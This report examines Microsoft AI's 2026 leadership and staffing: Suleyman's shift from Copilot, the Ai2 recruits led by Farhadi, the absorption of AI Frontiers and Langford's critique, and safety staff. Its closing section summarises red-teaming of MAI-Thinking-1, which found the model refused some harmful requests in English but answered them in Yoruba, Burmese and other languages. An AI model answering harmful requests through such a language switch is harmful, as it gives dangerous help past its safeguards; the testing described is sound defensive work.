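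Nadella and Suleyman presented the change as long planned, and Nadella wrote that they had been working towards it "for some time". Oreskovic read the move as a sign that Microsoft was growing more serious about its own models, and Reuters took a similar view in *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026).

The dates support part of this, since Microsoft had clearly planned to build frontier models well before March 2026. Suleyman told Decoder that Microsoft decided in early 2025 to build its own, and that the decision shaped its negotiations with OpenAI. The October 2025 contract and the team's creation in November fit that account, and both came before the adoption figures for early 2026.

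There is much less evidence that Suleyman had long planned to give up Copilot. According to Telecomlive, he told The Verge that he had seen the change coming nine months earlier, or about July 2025. But he was still hiring senior product managers that summer, and in November he indicated that he would keep Copilot, Bing and Edge. He may have been preparing deputies to take over, and he could hardly have announced a move to full-time frontier research before the OpenAI contract allowed it. Still, the only direct evidence that he planned to hand over the products comes from the two men who had the most reason to say so.

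Suleyman wrote in his memo that he had come to Microsoft "with an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence", which does not fit his statements in interviews. In December 2024 he told Patel that he had accepted Nadella's offer to run "all the consumer stuff" because it let him build an AI companion for hundreds of millions of people. He also said he preferred useful systems to "the theoretical super intelligence quest". When Decoder asked him in 2026 whether the present arrangement had been the plan when Microsoft hired him, he answered that it had been the plan for the last 18 months. By that account, the plan dates from about the time of the Patel interview, nine months after he joined.

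Jha's retirement probably explains the timing better than either side's account does. It left business Copilot without its long-time head just as Nadella wanted a single combined product, and Andreou was available to run it.

Suleyman kept his rank after the March memos. He still reported to Nadella and remained an executive vice president, and *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) still described him as chief executive of Microsoft AI in September 2026. He lost his seat on the SLT, but so did every other member when it ended, so the loss does not count against him in particular. Charlie Bell, who had overseen a security organisation of 10,000, fared much worse. Business Insider found him listed as "engineer" with no reports. Suleyman also remained visible in his new job, which Moneywise had expected to put him out of sight for years. By June 2026 his organisation had released seven new models,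 although he still told Decoder that OpenAI made the best models in the world.

However, his authority shrank. He lost most of his staff, the products with hundreds of millions of users, and a profitable search business. A former subordinate became his equal. He gained time for the Superintelligence Team, but by August 2026 *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) was describing Ali Farhadi, a recruit from the Allen Institute for AI, as the team's leader.

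## Researchers from Ai2 and the division of leadership, March to December 2026

Farhadi came to Microsoft in March 2026 with three colleagues from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit that Microsoft's late co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. His departure as Ai2's chief executive became public on 12 March, five days before the memos that moved Suleyman off Copilot. He confirmed the new job on LinkedIn a week after the memos, and GeekWire reported that all four would join Suleyman's organisation.

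Farhadi specialises in computer vision. He co-founded Xnor.ai, an Ai2 spin-out that Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, and led machine-learning work at Apple before returning to run Ai2 in July 2023. Hanna Hajishirzi co-led OLMo, Ai2's open language model, and Ranjay Krishna led Molmo, a family of models that handle images and text. Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's chief operating officer, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and co-founded the AI company Neon Labs. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their faculty positions at the University of Washington after joining Microsoft.

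Farhadi wrote that the job was a chance to do something "beyond what a frontier lab can do alone". Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the extreme frontier, where companies spend billions, and that the board had to ask whether a charity's funds were best spent trying to keep up.

People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that changes to Ai2's funding were another reason for the departures. Ai2 now relies mainly on the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created under instructions Allen left. The sources said the fund was replacing Ai2's annual budget with funding for individual proposals, and they expected it to favour practical uses of AI over open foundation models. The fund responded that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that it was still developing its strategy. Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully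 funded, so nobody had to leave for lack of money that year. But anyone who wanted to train much larger models had good reason to look elsewhere, and Hilf's public remarks support the sources on that point.

### The OLMo group

By May 2026 at least ten former Ai2 staff had moved to Microsoft, according to GeekWire. The other six were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. The ten included the core of the OLMo effort. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the former Ai2 researchers had joined the Superintelligence Team and were working on its core mission and on post-training. Their place on the team is better documented than that of most of the earlier recruits from DeepMind, for whom the public evidence shows only that they went to Microsoft or to Suleyman's division.

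Ai2 publishes its models' weights, training data, code and evaluation tools so outsiders can reproduce the work. Its OLMo group had built language models from raw data with far less money than a commercial laboratory has.

Microsoft could use that experience because it had decided to train its new models without copying other companies' models. In June 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) described a reasoning model that the division had trained on 30 trillion tokens of human-produced text and code. The division had used distillation from other companies' models in 2024, but did not use it for this model. With no stronger model to imitate, MAI-Thinking-1 had to learn reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its better-scoring attempts more likely. Microsoft AI trained three specialist versions, one for science and mathematics,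 one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into one model. These steps are part of post-training, the work that Microsoft mentioned when it confirmed the Ai2 hires.

How much the Ai2 group contributed to MAI-Thinking-1 is unknown. Technical reports on AI models often list their contributors, which can make them the best public evidence of who works at a laboratory. Microsoft AI signed the MAI-Thinking-1 report "The Microsoft AI Team", and its contents page has no section for contributors. Google's report on Gemma 3 and DeepSeek's on DeepSeek-V3, both of which Microsoft AI cites, name their authors individually.

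The reference list includes two papers that Hajishirzi and Lo co-wrote. *Olmix*, which Soldaini and Jordan also co-wrote, is about choosing the mix of sources in a model's training data, and *Signal and Noise* is about reducing uncertainty in language model evaluations. The citations show that Microsoft AI's researchers knew this work, but not that its authors helped build the model. Hajishirzi had arrived only about ten weeks before the report came out, so any work she did on the model was probably in the later stages.

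### The effect on Ai2

Hajishirzi was also a co-principal investigator on Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a five-year project to build open models for scientific research. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia back it with $152 million. GeekWire did not report whether she would keep her role in the project, though she might be able to through her university post. She had represented Ai2 at Nvidia's annual conference the week before GeekWire reported her move, and had appeared on a panel with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

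Ai2 replied that the work would continue. Peter Clark, its interim chief executive, said in March that OMAI had a "broad, experienced team". In May a spokesperson described the exits as "a small number of departures" and pointed to a new computing cluster that had just begun operating for the project. Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, stayed.

This is decent evidence that OMAI survived. It is weaker evidence about OLMo, because Ai2 lost the people at the centre of its main language-model project, even if they were few. Clark's plans also suggest a change of emphasis. In a Q&A on Ai2's site on 4 May, he still listed open models, but alongside longer-term research and applied work in scientific discovery, environmental science and embodied AI (AI that acts in the physical world, such as in robots). These priorities are close to what people expected the new funder to prefer.

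Microsoft has not adopted the group's openness for its own frontier models, and in August GeekWire found no sign that it would release them openly soon. Farhadi told the outlet that he was still "a big advocate of open source" and did not rule out an open release. He also said the field had changed since his time at Ai2, because there are now more credible open models from Western developers.

### Suleyman, Farhadi and Simonyan

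In May 2026 GeekWire described Suleyman as the leader of the Superintelligence Team. In August Foley's GeekWire profile of Farhadi called him the head of the team and gave his title as corporate vice president of AI. Microsoft does not appear to have announced a handover in between. The two descriptions are compatible because Suleyman runs Microsoft AI as a whole, and Farhadi can head the team inside it while Suleyman keeps the final say.

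The evidence on Farhadi's reporting line fits this reading, though it is thin. Windows Report's *Microsoft Expands Copilot Team With Key Hire*, summarising Business Insider, reported that Farhadi worked directly under Suleyman. It also wrongly described Suleyman as newly appointed to head Copilot, which he had just given up, so it is not a careful source. Still, a corporate vice president ranks one level below Suleyman, so reporting directly to him would be normal. Foley did not say whom Farhadi reported to.

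Farhadi told Foley that his job was to run the team from day to day. He said the team had "a long list of things that we believe we should be doing" and that he kept much of it on hold. His priority was to build good models, both general and specialized. The specialized models include one for health care, which Microsoft is developing with the Mayo Clinic from the hospital group's clinical data, and others for coding and cybersecurity. He argued that for much business work, a narrow model can match a larger one at a fraction of the cost.

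Suleyman remained the team's public voice. He presented its seven new models at Microsoft's Build conference in June and called them building blocks for superintelligence, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*. On 7 December he told a Fortune conference that Microsoft was deliberately two or perhaps three months behind the frontier because of the cost of being at the front, according to Lichtenberg's *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (2026). Whoever sets the team's strategy and answers to Nadella for its budget would normally make a choice of that size.

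The two men also talk about the goal differently. Suleyman predicted in December that AI would exceed human performance on many or most digital office tasks by 2028 at the latest. When Foley asked Farhadi about AGI, he replied, "I don't understand what that means." He expects AI companies to compete mainly on cost, reliability and specialised models. Their interviews suggest that Suleyman sets the mission and Farhadi gets the models built, though they may have been speaking to different audiences.

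The role of Simonyan, the chief scientist, is less clear. The March 2026 memos left his job unchanged, but then Farhadi arrived, another senior scientist who could be expected to direct the research. Microsoft has not publicly explained how the two divide the work. Simonyan might set the technical direction while Farhadi manages the people, or Simonyan might have duties across the whole division, but there is no evidence for either arrangement.

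There is also no evidence that Simonyan has left. In November 2026 a departing researcher, John Langford, complained about the "ex-Inflection leadership" of Microsoft AI. The phrase could describe Simonyan, but Langford did not name him and may have meant Suleyman and others.

### The move of AI Frontiers

Langford's complaint was about the largest known transfer of researchers into Suleyman's organisation in 2026. He had helped set up AI Frontiers, a lab within Microsoft Research, in 2023. In *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026), he explained that researchers working alone could no longer move fast enough to compete. The lab grew to about 50 people. Much of its work was on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Its best-known products include AutoGen, which coordinates several agents, and Fara, which operates a computer.

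Microsoft moved the lab into Microsoft AI in early September. Microsoft Research confirmed the move on its *AI Frontiers* page on 14 September and called the division "a natural fit". If all 50 went, they would have added about 8% to the 650 people Suleyman oversaw in May. Microsoft said only that they were joining the division, so some of them may work outside the Superintelligence Team.

Some soon left the company. Langford found places for the people he managed and then resigned. He wrote that every other founding leader of the lab "seems to have come to a similar conclusion" and declared AI Frontiers "over". Microsoft had said that the lab would pursue the same research in its new home, and its page listed Ece Kamar as corporate vice president and lab director, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). EconoTimes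 also noted that Langford might have meant only the original group. The lab has probably lost most of its founders and kept many of its staff. It is less clear whether Kamar is still there, because Langford named none of the others who left and company web pages are often out of date.

Langford objected mainly to Microsoft AI's approach, which he summarised as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He used "scaling" to mean making models better chiefly by making them bigger and improving their data. He granted that this works and that its returns are more predictable than those of research. But he said he could not get new methods adopted, or even seriously considered, at Microsoft AI.

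"Not research" is an overstatement, because the technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 describes experiments on model design. Microsoft AI tests proposed changes on a "scaling ladder", a series of models from 365 million active parameters (those the model uses for each token) up to about 35 billion. For each change, the researchers work out how much computation and training time the existing design would need to reach the same quality. Microsoft AI kept the existing design over one alternative that put groups of specialised sub-networks in every layer instead of every second one. To match the alternative's quality, the existing design would have needed 3% more computation but only 82% of the alternative's training time, because the alternative ran more slowly on real hardware.

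The experiments are careful, but many of the parts they test come from other laboratories' published work, and the ladder makes untried ideas hard to adopt. Microsoft AI wants evidence at several model sizes because the benefit of an innovation often shrinks as models grow.

Langford's own example, the Full Bandwidth Transformer he had worked on, shows the difficulty. It changes the standard design of language models to make them more capable by feeding information back through the network. EconoTimes reports that models with this design and one billion parameters, trained on up to 400 billion tokens, matched or nearly matched standard models trained on about 50% more text. MAI-Thinking-1 has 35 times as many active parameters as the Full Bandwidth models, and its main training run used 75 times as much text, so Langford's result belongs near the bottom of the ladder.

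He answered that experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, suggested that a variant might match a standard model twice its size. Halving the cost of training and running models would be worth a great deal to an industry whose investments, by his estimate, approach a trillion dollars. Nothing he cited shows that the gain would hold at Microsoft AI's scale, but Microsoft AI has enough computers to test it, whereas AI Frontiers often had too few. His account is also one-sided, and Microsoft's page predates it by almost two months. Even so, the account is hard to reconcile with Suleyman's remark to Axios in November 2025 that he wanted more fundamental research skills.

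### Microsoft's other AI groups

Before September, Microsoft Research nominally explored new methods while Microsoft AI built the models that went into products, but their work overlapped. Langford knew of at least four separate efforts to develop the software for building models, one of them in AI Frontiers. The September transfer moved the boundary between the two organisations but did not remove it. Microsoft Research still exists, and Langford considered returning there. He decided against it, partly because he doubted that its research would reach products and partly because he feared another reorganisation.

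Microsoft's science president, Peter Lee, is also leaving after 16 years, according to *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team* (Herrera, 2026). Lee helped shape the company's research but was not on Suleyman's team, and nothing connects his exit to the end of AI Frontiers as a separate lab.

CoreAI, the division under Jay Parikh that competed for Meta's staff in 2025, makes platforms and tools for software developers. The Copilot organisation is a third neighbouring group and by far the largest whose size is known. *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Andreou oversaw 11,000 people by late June 2026, about 17 times as many as Suleyman had in May.

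### Safety and alignment staff

At the December conference, Suleyman said that safety, alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend) and containment were the priority. "I think it's the only thing that matters," he said, according to Lichtenberg. Microsoft does not appear to have named a head of safety or alignment for the Superintelligence Team.

The report on MAI-Thinking-1 has the best information on who does this work, though it describes groups rather than individuals. Microsoft AI's own safety researchers and hired outside annotators "red-teamed" the model, meaning they attacked it on purpose to find weaknesses. Over 15 rounds they ran more than 2,170 scenarios, each a conversation of five to ten turns in which the tester tried to make the model break a policy. Microsoft's company-wide AI Red Team and outside firms then tested it independently. They found, for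 example, that the model reliably refused some harmful requests in English but answered them in Yoruba, Burmese and other languages. Microsoft AI added training data in the affected languages, which closed much of the gap.

Some of the people who check the team's models therefore work outside it, which is a sensible safeguard. However, the internal testers did not test the model's use of tools, although Microsoft AI had trained it to write code with them. Nobody ran structured tests of dangerous capabilities, such as how far the model could help someone build a weapon, because Microsoft AI left these out of scope for the release.

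Two executives have relevant jobs or experience. Trevor Callaghan was vice president for responsible AI under Suleyman in October 2025, but his background is in law, and his role in frontier-model safety is not public. Kamar has more relevant research experience. According to her Microsoft profile, she has spent a decade studying AI's effects on society and helped build the company's responsible-AI programme. AI Frontiers had also done red-teaming and safety research on agents. If Kamar and the AI Frontiers researchers stayed after September, Suleyman's organisation gained experience in the area its own testers had left out.

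On 14 September, the day Microsoft Research confirmed the lab's move, Microsoft AI used *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) to open a public consultation on a code of conduct for its models.
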